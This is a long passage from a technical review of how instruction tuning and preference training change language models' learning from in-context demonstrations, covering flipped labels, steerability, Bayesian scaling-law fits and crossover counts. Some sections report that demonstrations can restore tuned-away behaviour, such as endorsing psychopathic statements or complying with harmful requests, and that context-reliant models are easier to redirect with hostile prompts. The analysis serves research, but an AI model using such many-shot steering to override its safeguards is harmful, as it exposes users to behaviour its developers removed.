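These results do not show what instruction tuning changed. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may create priors too strong for demonstrations to override, which is a different explanation from weaker learning. They also suggest overtraining on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks as explanations. Their scores are averaged over all numbers of demonstrations from one to the maximum, so a model that starts lower and a model that improves more slowly as demonstrations are added could get the same score.

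The prompts were also short, at no more than 1,024 tokens, and longer ones might have closed the gap, at least on tasks where the tuned model was still learning. The loss does not extend to every task that depends on new information. On a number game with up to 25 examples, the tuned versions of all three models were slightly more accurate than the base versions.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

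Comparing finished chat models with their originals can't show when the loss occurs, so Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested copies of models saved during fine-tuning. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they fine-tuned a model towards one side.

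The study steered the models with explicit instructions, not demonstrations. An instruction might be to put individual autonomy first, even if this conflicted with what the model would otherwise recommend. The study therefore measures whether a model can adopt a view described in the prompt. The ability to learn the same view from examples might decline faster, more slowly, or not at all.

GPT-4.1 mini and models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 families started out easy to steer to either side. With a neutral prompt, they switched almost entirely to the trained side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow the other side declined more gradually. It also declined on questions about work and family, two subjects the training left out.

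Preference-based training also reduced steerability. These methods usually penalize the model for departing from the original model, and at the same number of training steps, a weaker penalty reduced steerability more.

A prior that simply keeps growing could produce this order of events, although the order seems to suggest two separate changes, first in what the model prefers and then in what it can do. Suppose an instruction adds 6 to the log odds of the untrained side. The invented figures below show what would happen as training lowered the starting log odds.

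| Log odds before the instruction | Untrained side, neutral prompt | Untrained side, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.8% |
| −3 | 5% | 95% |
| −9 | 0.01% | 5% |

The instruction changes the log odds by 6 in every row. Between the first two rows, the default changes and the instruction still works. Between the last two, the instruction stops working, even though the default has little room left to change.

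The standard theory of preference training predicts a shift of this kind. In Dierking and colleagues' formula for the ideal result, training changes the log odds between two answers by *β* times the difference in their rewards, where a larger *β* means a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. If the difference in rewards stayed the same whatever else was in the prompt, training would change the starting log odds but not the prompt's effect on them. Actual training only rewards answers to the prompts it includes, so it may not reach this ideal on other prompts.

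Another test seems to favour a loss of ability as the explanation. Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify which answer expressed a given side, without asking them to adopt it. Success on this task fell at about the same rate as steerability, and the models failed it on most of the questions where steering failed, though brief retraining on recognition questions brought steerability back from near zero to over 90%. But a model that always picks the trained side's answer would also fail the recognition test, so an overwhelming prior could still explain both failures.

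The models' free-form answers declined later than their multiple-choice answers. Some saved copies that no longer picked the side they hadn't been trained on from a list could still argue for it when they wrote freely. A multiple-choice test, including one with flipped labels, can therefore make a model appear to have lost an ability it still has.

### An ability that the prompt format hides

A tuned model sometimes keeps an ability but uses it less in certain kinds of prompt. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most made more errors after instruction tuning when the prompt used a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

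Removing the template from the tuned models' prompts lowered the errors again, in some cases below those of the original models. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The template reduced the share of attention given to the user's text. When Wang and colleagues artificially raised that share, recall with the template rose to 93.8%, so the shift in attention probably explains part of the loss.

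Their explanation is that the model can answer many training conversations from what it already knows. Training on these conversations teaches it to rely less on the user's text and to treat the markers as a cue to do so. Conversations that depended on the user's text were rare in the common open-source datasets they examined.

Demonstrations normally sit in the user's part of the prompt, so a chat template might weaken their effect too. But finding a sentence is much easier than learning a rule, and these models are now more than two years old. The template is also unlikely to explain the Spectrum Suite results, because Sorensen and colleagues tried three layouts for each tuned model, including one without chat markers, and reported the best result.

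How the prompt presents its evidence also matters. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studies prompts that contain a false statement about something the model knows. Instruction-tuned models from three families followed a brief, unsupported falsehood much less often than their base models did, but the difference nearly disappeared when a coherent passage made the false claim. If tuning had reduced the use of context in general, it should have done so in both cases.

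A flipped label is more like the brief falsehood, since each demonstration gives an answer that looks wrong without giving a reason for it. Tuned models might therefore resist bare flipped labels but accept them if the prompt explained where the reversal came from. This is only a guess, because the study was about facts rather than labelling rules.

### Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt

If fine-tuning weakens in-context learning because it leaves out demonstrations, including them should prevent the damage. In one case, symbol tuning, training with demonstrations made instruction-tuned models better at learning from examples with arbitrary labels.

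Sorensen and colleagues tested the idea on a wider range of tasks with a method they call Spectrum Tuning. Each training sequence has a task description followed by many examples in random order, and the model predicts each output in turn. It usually has only the description when predicting the first output, but can also use the preceding examples for later ones. They trained base models this way for one pass through the data and tested them on tasks from other sources.

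On multiple-choice tasks, the trained models gave the right answer a higher probability than their base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in 10, higher in 3 and lower in 2. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples. But these models had never gone through ordinary instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would restore this ability in a chat model.

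Including examples can help a lot when the aim is to do well on a single task. On the 23 reasoning tasks in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 62.6% after fine-tuning on 30 examples without demonstrations in its prompts, about 10 points less than with them. In a smaller comparison on eight of the tasks, most of the improvement came from the first demonstration in the training prompts, and having more than about five added little or nothing.

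Fine-tuning that improves a model on the trained task can make it worse on others. In the simple model that Lee and colleagues analyse, adding demonstrations of *θ*₀ to value-only fine-tuning removes the remaining error on *θ*₀ when examples are unlimited, but it quadruples the excess error on the reversed rule. The model learns an adjustment suited to examples that follow *θ*₀ and applies it even when they don't.

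Their experiment with Qwen showed a similar trade-off. With seven examples in the prompt, adding demonstrations to the value-only training reduced the loss on humanities questions from 2.4 points to 1.8, but increased it in science and maths from 0.4 points to 6.5. To preserve the general ability to learn from examples, the training prompts probably need to cover many different tasks, as they do in symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning.

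Text that supports the answer can have a similar effect to demonstrations. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) proposes placing relevant information before each target answer during training, so that the model learns to base its answers on the prompt. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi measured the effect of more informative training prompts in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt contained eight documents, with none, four or all eight from the question's own field.

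Adding more documents from the right field made the models better at using documents that supported the correct answer. It also made them worse at answering without documents and easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer. The proposed explanation is that a model needs to store less information in its weights if the prompt already provides it.

On this view, the two effects of fine-tuning have a common cause. Training encourages a model to store the answers when useful context is missing, and to look for them in the prompt when it is present. A developer who wants users to be able to override the model's habits may welcome the second effect, but it would also make the model easier to redirect with a hostile prompt.

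When Uzunoglu and colleagues updated only the attention layers on prompts with relevant documents, the models relied more on the prompt. Updating only the feed-forward layers made them more robust when the documents were missing or wrong. In the linear model, by contrast, changes to attention destroyed the model's ability to use context, because the training prompts contained only the question. So knowing which weights fine-tuning changed is not enough to predict its effect on in-context learning.

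Uzunoglu and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a flipped-label test. They trained very small models from scratch on four simple tasks, varying the number of demonstrations in the training prompts. They then tested the models with prompts that demonstrated either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. For instance, in a task that swaps 0 and 1, the wrong demonstrations left every digit unchanged.

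On tasks with binary digits and with strings, models that had trained with more demonstrations were more easily misled by demonstrations of a wrong rule. This held even when every model saw the same number of demonstrations in the test. The wrong demonstrations weakened the trained rule but did not reliably replace it. Accuracy on the correct rule fell towards chance, whereas on a task with two possible answers, a model that had fully adopted the opposite rule would have scored below chance.

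The results differed for the other two tasks. Extra demonstrations in training made no difference for single-digit arithmetic, and they mattered only at the greatest length for a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to depend on demonstrations when this is easier than learning the rule itself. Training with examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use them.

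The choice of training examples matters too. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares ways of choosing examples for training on translation, database queries and other language tasks, using four open models. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from closely related examples in the prompt at test time. Models trained with examples similar to the question became more inclined to copy labels and did worse on questions that had no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

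A model can produce flipped answers by copying labels from similar demonstrations, without learning the reversed rule. A fair test of whether fine-tuning has preserved learning from context would therefore need new reviews that don't closely resemble any of the demonstrations.

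## Whether fine-tuning changes where the learning curve starts or how it rises

The three views predict different changes in a model's learning curve after fine-tuning.

| View | Start of the curve | Evidence from each demonstration | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning shifts a starting probability | Lower | Same | Same |
| Some priors set a limit | Often lower | Can be the same | Lower, however long the prompt |
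| Fine-tuning weakens learning from context | Can be the same | Less | Same or lower |

The third column refers to log odds, since a lower start by itself makes probabilities climb more slowly at first.

Arora and colleagues have come closest to testing these predictions. They fitted learning curves with a formula that has separate terms for the start, the rise and the ceiling. They applied it first to small artificial models, where they could control the amount of fine-tuning, and then to one pair of real models.

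### The terms of the Bayesian scaling law

The formula describes an ideal learner that knows a fixed set of tasks but doesn't know which of them the prompt demonstrates.

- The task prior has the symbol *ρ* (rho).
- The per-example probability, *P*, is the average probability that a task gives to a demonstration like those in the prompt. If the labels are flipped, *P* is high under the reversed rule and low under the ordinary one.
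- The efficiency coefficient, *K*, sets how far each demonstration moves the learner. At a *K* of 0.1, ten demonstrations count as one full piece of evidence.

Arora and colleagues added *K* to Bayes' rule because a language model processes each demonstration in several pieces, and because some demonstrations are more informative than others.

After *n* demonstrations, the weight on task *m* is *ρₘ* × *Pₘ*^(*Kn*). The law predicts the next demonstration by averaging the tasks' predictions according to those weights:

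probability = Σ (*ρₘ* × *Pₘ*^(*Kn*) × *Pₘ*) / Σ (*ρₘ* × *Pₘ*^(*Kn*))

where Σ means adding up over all the tasks.

In full, the law needs a value of *P* for every pairing of a demonstrated task with a task the learner might consider. A learning curve reveals only the values where the two match, because the learner ends up sure of the demonstrated task. The simplest version, which Arora and colleagues call scoring-wise, therefore assumes that all the wrong tasks give the demonstrations the same probability. For one demonstrated task, that leaves four numbers: its prior *ρ*, the efficiency *K*, and the probability of a demonstration under the right task and under the wrong ones, which we can call *R* and *W*. The log odds on the demonstrated task are then

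ln(*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)) + *n* × *K* × ln(*R* / *W*)

Bayes' rule gives this straight line. The line omits the discount for later examples that Bigelow and colleagues use. The prior sets where the line starts, *K* and the ratio of *R* to *W* set its slope, and the probability of the demonstrated answer levels off at *R*. So a shifted starting probability means a lower *ρ*, a limit on how high the probability can rise means a lower *R*, and weakened learning means a lower *K*.

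The law can't represent a ceiling that arises when the influence of the examples fades but that of the prior doesn't. As long as *R* is larger than *W*, the log odds keep rising and the probability the learner assigns to the demonstrated task approaches 1.

### Five hidden Markov models

Arora and colleagues tested the law on tasks whose true priors they knew by training models on artificial text from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of symbols. At each step it is in one of several hidden states, emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on that state, and moves at random to its next state (*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*, 2023). An observer sees only the symbols. Two hidden Markov models can use the same symbols but differ in which symbols tend to follow which, so a short sequence often gives a good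 idea of which one produced it.

The approach comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), in which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues treated each machine as a task and showed that in-context learning appears when the pretraining text comes from a mixture of such machines. Arora and colleagues used the same kind of dataset, with 50 symbols and an equal share of the text from each of five machines. They trained networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, ranging from 1 to 16 layers and about 8 to 114 million parameters.

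A demonstration here is a sequence of 3 to 10 symbols. The prompt joins many demonstrations from the same machine, with separators between them. The score is the probability the network gives to the correct last symbol of each sequence. The network has to infer from the demonstrations which of several known tasks it faces, even though there are no labels to flip.

The law fitted the pretrained networks well, with a typical error of 2.8% of the average probability, against 2.7% for the best rival formula. The scoring-wise version of the law was better than its rivals at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5%. Its error was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve. But the full version did worst of all, at 18.2%, so Bayes' rule alone evidently isn't enough for good predictions. The law also needs few enough free parameters for a short curve to determine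 them.

The fitted values mostly made sense. *K* tended to be higher in deeper networks and with longer demonstrations, which carry more information. The fitted priors were roughly equal, like the true shares. They were further from equal when the demonstrations were short, which must be an estimation error because the true shares didn't change. A fitted prior can therefore be somewhat wrong even when the researchers generated all the training data.

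### Supervised fine-tuning on one of the five

Arora and colleagues next continued training on sequences from only one of the machines. They used seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of the number of pretraining examples, and refitted the law for each. If fine-tuning only shifts a starting probability, the priors of the other four machines should fall while their values of *R* stay the same.

With light fine-tuning, that is mostly what happened. Past a certain amount of data, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured machine, but the networks could still predict the others well after enough demonstrations. With heavier fine-tuning, *R* also fell for the four disfavoured machines, so even unlimited demonstrations would leave a network worse at those tasks than before fine-tuning.

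Two of the views may therefore describe different amounts of the same training. The experiment provides less evidence about weakened learning, because the analysis focuses on *ρ* and *R* and barely covers *K*.

Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before either the priors or the per-example probabilities changed much. Arora and colleagues took this to mean that fine-tuning becomes more superficial as models grow. Part of the difference came from how they had pretrained the networks. When all the networks trained for the same number of steps, the small ones were still well short of what they could learn. The 3-layer network had a loss of 1.382 on new data, compared with 1.332 for the 16-layer one. When each network got the same total computation, the losses were 1.341 and 1.330. In an appendix, the researchers say that the equal-step runs overstated the effect of size. Even the largest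 network was about 70 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model, so the trend is a weak basis for predictions about current models.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. In this experiment, the preferred sequence came from the favoured machine and the rejected one from any of the other four. The amount of DPO data ranged from 0.1% to 10% of the pretraining examples, a tenth of the amounts used for supervised fine-tuning.

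A very small amount of DPO suppressed the disfavoured machines so thoroughly that demonstrations no longer restored them. With more DPO, the networks also got worse at the favoured machine, and eventually the learning curves collapsed.

The damage to the favoured task occurs because DPO's objective rewards an increase in the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities fall. Suppose both outputs start with a probability of 1 in 100. If the preferred output falls to 1 in 1,000 and the rejected one to 1 in 1,000,000, the ratio between them has improved a thousandfold, although both outputs are now less likely.

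None of the formulas fit the collapsed curves. In the equal-step networks, the scoring-wise law's typical error rose from 5 or 6% of the average probability after the lightest DPO training to more than a thousand times the average after the heaviest, when the average had dropped almost to zero. In the networks with equal computation, the error after DPO averaged only 8.5%, so the severity of the collapse may depend on how the networks were pretrained and how long DPO continued.

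A lower prior on the disfavoured machines can't account for this, because it would leave the favoured one intact. Weaker learning from context doesn't explain it well either, because the networks should have given the favoured machine a high probability even without demonstrations. It looks more like general damage to what the networks had learned. A developer who monitored the probability of preferred outputs would have a chance to stop fine-tuning before the damage became severe.

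### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

To compare real models, Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version on six tests. Two were the reasoning benchmarks LogiQA and CREAK. Three measured whether the model would endorse statements typical of a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person, and one measured the probability the model assigned to sample answers to harmful requests.

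On all four kinds of discouraged behaviour, the tuned model had a lower fitted prior than the original. As the number of demonstrations grew, its posterior (the probability of the demonstrated task given the demonstrations so far) still approached its maximum. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks and leaves the model's knowledge of each task unchanged. They suggest this may be because instruction tuning uses much less computation than pretraining.

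The learning curves support the practical part of this conclusion, that examples could bring back behaviour that tuning had made less likely. But the claim that only the prior changed conflicts with the other fitted values, which the researchers list in an appendix. The table gives *K* and *R* for both versions, with a range for *R* on the personality tests because each involves two tasks.

| Test | *K*, base | *K*, tuned | *R*, base | *R*, tuned |
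|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| CREAK | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Both numbers changed on every test. On the personality tests, *K* fell by more than half, but the slope of the line also depends on *R* and *W*. For Machiavellianism, suppose that *W* is 1 − *R*. The base model then has an *R* of 0.61 and a *W* of 0.39, so each example would add 0.160 × ln(0.61 / 0.39), or about 0.07, to the log odds. The tuned model has an *R* of 0.99 and a *W* of 0.01, so each example would add about 0.31, more than four times as much, despite the lower *K*. The tuned model starts further from the discouraged behaviour, moves towards it faster and ends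 up adopting it more completely.

For the harmful requests, the ceiling changed in the opposite direction. *R* fell from 0.85 to 0.39, so according to the law, fine-tuning would have imposed a limit by more than halving the level that examples could reach.

This result is tentative because the law fits this test much worse than the personality tests. The law's typical error for the tuned model was 19% of the average probability on this test, compared with about 2% on the personality tests. The test also measures the probability of particular sample answers, so a tuned model could comply with a request in its own style and still give the sample wording a low probability. The base model's performance also declined in very long prompts, whereas the law's curve can only rise towards *R*.

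The saturating posteriors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the formula guarantees that any task with an *R* above *W* eventually reaches a posterior near 1. The measurements show only how soon this happens. A posterior near 1 also doesn't mean that the behaviour is near certain, since its probability levels off at *R*, which was 0.39 for the tuned model on harmful requests.

The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Meta's tuning of Llama 3.1 8B may have been light enough to act mainly on the prior, as the lightest fine-tuning of the artificial networks did. If that is because the tuning used a small share of the computation, a model with much longer post-training could show a different result.

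### Rival curves that fit about as well

Arora and colleagues also fitted the law to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average normalised error was 0.1628 for the scoring-wise version of the law, 0.1599 for a logistic curve drawn against the logarithm of the number of examples, and 0.1675 for a power law. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant.

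The logistic curve and the power law have no term for a prior, yet they fit the same data about as well as the law that has one. That law's good fit is therefore not evidence that a model contains a prior of the fitted size, or that *K* corresponds to anything in how the model learns. The law also extends short curves more accurately, which would be stronger evidence, but those results come from the artificial networks.

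Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they model growing outbreaks. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) points out that a model's parameters can remain uncertain even when its curve closely fits the case numbers.

### How a lower prior and a lower K give the same short curve

A small calculation shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose a demonstrated answer has probability 0.9 under the demonstrated rule and 0.1 under the ordinary one. Before fine-tuning, the model has a prior of 1% on the demonstrated rule and a *K* of 0.4. Each of the other rows changes one number: the prior falls to 0.01%, *K* falls to 0.14, or *R* falls to 0.3.

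| Demonstrations | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11% | 30% | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| Lower prior | 10% | 10% | 18% | 89% | 90% |
| Lower *K* | 11% | 13% | 18% | 56% | 90% |
| Lower *R* | 10% | 11% | 15% | 28% | 30% |

After any of the three changes, a model that used to follow eight demonstrations mostly doesn't. An experimenter who stopped at eight would have trouble telling the changes apart, because the three fine-tuned models' scores differ by at most 3 points at each length up to that point, and with 100 test questions a score of 18% has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. At 16 demonstrations, the three models score 89%, 56% and 28%.

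The column for zero demonstrations barely shows the change in the prior. The prior on the demonstrated rule falls a hundredfold in the second row, but the probability of the demonstrated answer only falls from 10.8% to 10.0%, because nearly all of that probability comes from the ordinary rule, which gives the answer a probability of 0.1. A zero-shot test can reveal a shifted prior only if the demonstrated answer is very improbable under the ordinary rule.

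*R* is especially hard to estimate from a short prompt. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on forecasting with S-shaped curves, explains that these curves are hard to identify from noisy data that don't cover their whole range. Early data from a growth curve are sensitive to the growth rate but provide little information about the final level. This could affect the base Llama model's *R* of 0.85 on harmful requests, because its *K* was only 0.015 and the curve may not have come close to its fitted limit before the prompt was full.

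### Models that don't update as the law assumes

The scaling law assumes that every demonstration causes the same correct update, scaled by a constant *K*. But Gupta and colleagues found in coin-flip experiments that instruction tuning can change how quickly a model forgets earlier evidence. The law has no term for forgetting, so a change in forgetting could appear as a change in *K*, *ρ* or *R*.

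In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a hundred coin flips one at a time and asked for the probability of heads after each. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Some small models also gave visibly different curves when the same flips arrived in a single prompt instead of over many turns, so a fitted *K* partly reflects how the experimenter presents the evidence. The study had no base models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused any of these errors.

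A second experiment in the same study affects how *R* should be interpreted. The law assumes that a model's predictions follow from the task it has identified. Samanta and colleagues gave models 50 ratings from one of four types of film viewer, with anonymous labels in place of the titles, and asked which type the viewer was and how that viewer would rate another film. Larger models were better at recognising the type, but their predicted ratings were not reliably more accurate. If models similarly recognise that labels are flipped but fail to apply the rule, *R* could be lower without any change in the prior.

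### Measuring the start and the rise separately

One way to separate the effects of two parameters is to measure one of them in another experiment. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) addresses a similar problem in models of human behaviour, where a strong prior and noisy senses both make people respond less to what they perceive. Fixing either quantity at its true value made the estimate of the other considerably more accurate.

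For language models, arbitrary labels could provide the separate measurement, since the prior has little effect on them. An experimenter could estimate *K* from the curve for arbitrary labels and hold it fixed when fitting the curve for flipped labels. This would work only if *K* were about the same in both conditions. *K* varied from 0.026 to 1.539 across the six tests of the tuned Llama model, so the two sets of prompts would have to use the same reviews and layout.

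Another approach is to subtract the starting point. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up the changes in a model's log odds as it reads successive pieces of evidence about a hypothesis, so every model starts at zero regardless of its prior. After 16 pieces, Qwen3 with thinking mode off had raised its odds on the true answer about 2.7-fold, and Claude Opus 5 had raised its odds about 1.4-fold. Taking the same measure before and after fine-tuning would seem to allow a direct comparison of how the two curves rise.

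The change in log odds on the answer can still mislead if the prompts are short. In the table of invented numbers, the original model and the one with the lower prior have the same *K*, and four demonstrations add 3.5 to the log odds on the demonstrated rule in both. But an experimenter can observe only the log odds on the answer, which rise by 1.28 in the original model and by 0.03 in the other, so the model with the lower prior would appear to have almost stopped learning.

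The surest method is to keep adding examples until the curves from before and after fine-tuning both flatten. The flat part gives *R*. If the prior is small, the starting level gives *W*, and the position and steepness of the rise give *ρ* and *K*. Arora and colleagues ran the right kind of experiment in their Llama comparison by filling the available prompt length, but they did not use flipped labels.

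## What the number of demonstrations needed measures

The crossover formula implies that a high crossover count can result from either a stronger prior or slower learning from the demonstrations. So although anyone who can prompt a model can measure the count, it doesn't show on its own how firmly fine-tuning fixed an answer.

A prior that resists examples in the prompt may still change quickly with more training. Flan-PaLM barely responded to eight demonstrations with flipped labels, but it followed them far more often after a fairly short round of symbol tuning. Even a perfect crossover count would therefore measure only how firmly a prior holds against prompts, not against further training.

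### When the count ranks priors correctly

Suppose we give the same demonstrations to two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in fine-tuning. The checkpoint that needs more demonstrations has the stronger prior if each demonstration adds the same evidence in both and their curves have the same ceiling. In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, *γ* and *α* would have to be the same for both checkpoints, so that only the starting log odds, *b*, could differ.

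Even then, the count exaggerates differences in prior strength, because later demonstrations add less evidence. With an *α* of 0.5, a checkpoint that crosses at 400 demonstrations has a prior twice as strong, in log odds, as one that crosses at 100. With an *α* of 0.8, its prior is only about a third stronger. The counts put the checkpoints in the right order, but measuring the gap between them requires *α*, which can only be estimated from a whole curve.

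A lower ceiling raises the number of demonstrations needed, even if the ceiling stays above 50%. An example uses the scaling law from Arora and colleagues, with a prior of 1% on the demonstrated rule, an efficiency *K* of 0.4, and a probability of 0.1 for the demonstrated answer under the ordinary rule. If the curve levels off at 90%, the model crosses 50% after about 5 demonstrations. With a ceiling of 55% it crosses after about 10, and with a ceiling of 51% after about 13. With a ceiling below 50% it never crosses, even though the prior is still 1%.

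Fine-tuning can change how fast a model learns from examples even when they don't contradict the prior. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, using identical prompts with natural labels. The tuned model did much better. The base model stayed near chance with one to five demonstrations per type and was still making some gains between 50 and 70. If flipped labels gave the same pattern, the base model could have the higher crossover count despite its weaker prior.

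The count is also only as precise as the spacing between the numbers of demonstrations tested. In the film-review test by Krishna Kumar, the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B both crossed somewhere between four and eight demonstrations, so the count doesn't show whether one needed more than the other.

### A model that never crosses

If a model is still more likely to give its usual answer when the prompt is full, the number of demonstrations tested is only a lower bound on its crossover count, and there may be no crossover at all. To turn that into a bound on the strength of the prior, we need to know how fast the model learns from the demonstrations.

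For example, suppose a model hasn't crossed after 128 demonstrations. If *γ* and *α* are both 0.5, the demonstrations have added about 5.7 to the log odds, so the prior odds on the demonstrated answer must have been below about 1 to 290. If *γ* is only 0.1, they have added about 1.1, so even a mild prior against that answer, with odds almost as high as 1 to 3, could have kept the model from crossing.

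Researchers comparing many models should include those that never cross the threshold and report their counts as lower bounds. Leaving them out would remove some of the strongest priors and make the average count too low.

Using the count also assumes that the demonstrated answer stays ahead once it has overtaken the usual one. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Its performance collapsed with up to five ordinary demonstrations and was still erratic at eight, but with more it matched Google's Gemma 2. If results with flipped labels varied like this, a model could switch to the demonstrated answer and then back, and a test with too few demonstrations could miss the reversal.

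### When any added text weakens the habit

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found a habit that weakened no matter which examples they added to the prompt. They studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned on public data. About 250 of the training prompts credit someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, and the model answers, for instance, that James Watt did not invent the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

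The habit came from fine-tuning. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these rejections, or with more examples of true claims answered properly, the models rejected fewer true claims.

They then put example conversations in front of questions about real inventions. Some examples showed the model accepting a true claim, others showed it rejecting a claim in the style of the training data, and others came from unrelated datasets. With every kind of example, the model wrongly rejected true claims less often than it did with no examples. The rate of wrong rejections was lower with ten examples of rejection than with one example of a correct answer.

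The paper gives conflicting accounts of how adding rejection examples affected the rate. The main text reports that more examples raised it, but a caption reports that more tokens lowered it. In both accounts, the rate stayed below its starting level.

The correct examples weakened the habit, but so did unrelated conversations, so part of the effect must have come from adding any context at all. An experimenter who tested only the correct examples would have concluded that the examples had overridden a weak prior. In the formula, the added context would change *b*, and the formula would wrongly count that change as evidence from the demonstrations.

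Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 learned the habit from short questions with nothing before them, so any earlier conversation makes a prompt less like the ones it learned from. They did not test this, but *Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers some support from a different habit, models' tendency to reason at less length when their prompts contain irrelevant text. After a model was fine-tuned on problems that often followed a passage of Shakespeare or an unrelated conversation, its reasoning stayed close to its normal length even after 32,000 irrelevant tokens, although its performance still suffered.

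Two checkpoints could therefore have the same prior in an empty prompt but different crossover counts, because only one was fine-tuned to show the habit in long prompts. That difference in robustness matters to a developer who wants the habit to last, even though the starting probability is the same.

Averages can hide this kind of disturbance. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) put up to 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Individual answers changed in both directions, so many of the changes cancelled out in overall accuracy. The effects of 10 and 100 tokens on individual questions were only moderately correlated, at 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.54 for GPT-5.5. A control for added context should therefore compare results on each question with and without the added text, not just the average scores.

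### Longer prompts can make learning worse

A longer prompt provides more evidence but can make the model worse at using it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the prompts were well within the models' stated length limits. Performance dropped similarly even when the evidence came right before the question.

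In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance dropped sharply beyond 900 in-context examples, even in larger models. But Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising or levelled off on nearly all their datasets, in some cases past 2,000 examples. So there is no fixed length at which demonstrations stop helping. Arora and colleagues found that many models got worse near the end of their context windows and discarded the last tenth of each curve.

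This matters most for models that never cross. A model that would otherwise cross at 1,200 demonstrations might start to deteriorate at 900. Its failure to cross would then look like a very firm prior or a ceiling.

The number of items in a prompt can matter more than their length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studied models processing many items in one prompt, which becomes harder as the number of items grows. Padding each item from about 136 to 326 tokens barely changed performance. A control that matches only token count may therefore miss some of the difficulty of handling many separate demonstrations.

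The choice of filler matters too. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of a set of exam questions correctly when the prompts contained no filler. The researchers then extended the prompts to 4,096 tokens in three ways.

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from the model | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

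Hiding the text leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and such gaps never occur in the model's training. A researcher who used blank space as the control would attribute a 23-point drop to length, although ordinary text of the same length lowers the score by less than 2 points.

### Copying labels without learning the rule

The demonstrated answer can also become more probable because the model repeats labels it has just seen. Liu showed this with demonstrations that all had the same label. Qwen3-8B identified 42% of dog descriptions correctly when seven of the eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", and none when all eight were. That drop would look like a sudden crossover on a learning curve, but the model had not learned any rule for telling cats from dogs.

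A model can copy a repeated label even when it has computed the right answer. Liu read off the top answer at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B and found that the middle layers were almost always right, but later layers replaced that answer with the repeated label. So a crossover doesn't show that the original association has disappeared or even weakened.

This is a particular problem for tests of suppressed behaviour. If every demonstration shows a model complying with a harmful request, and every answer begins the same way, the model could reach the crossover by repeating the opening words. Bigelow and colleagues avoided a simple version of this problem by balancing "Yes" and "No" answers in their personality tests.

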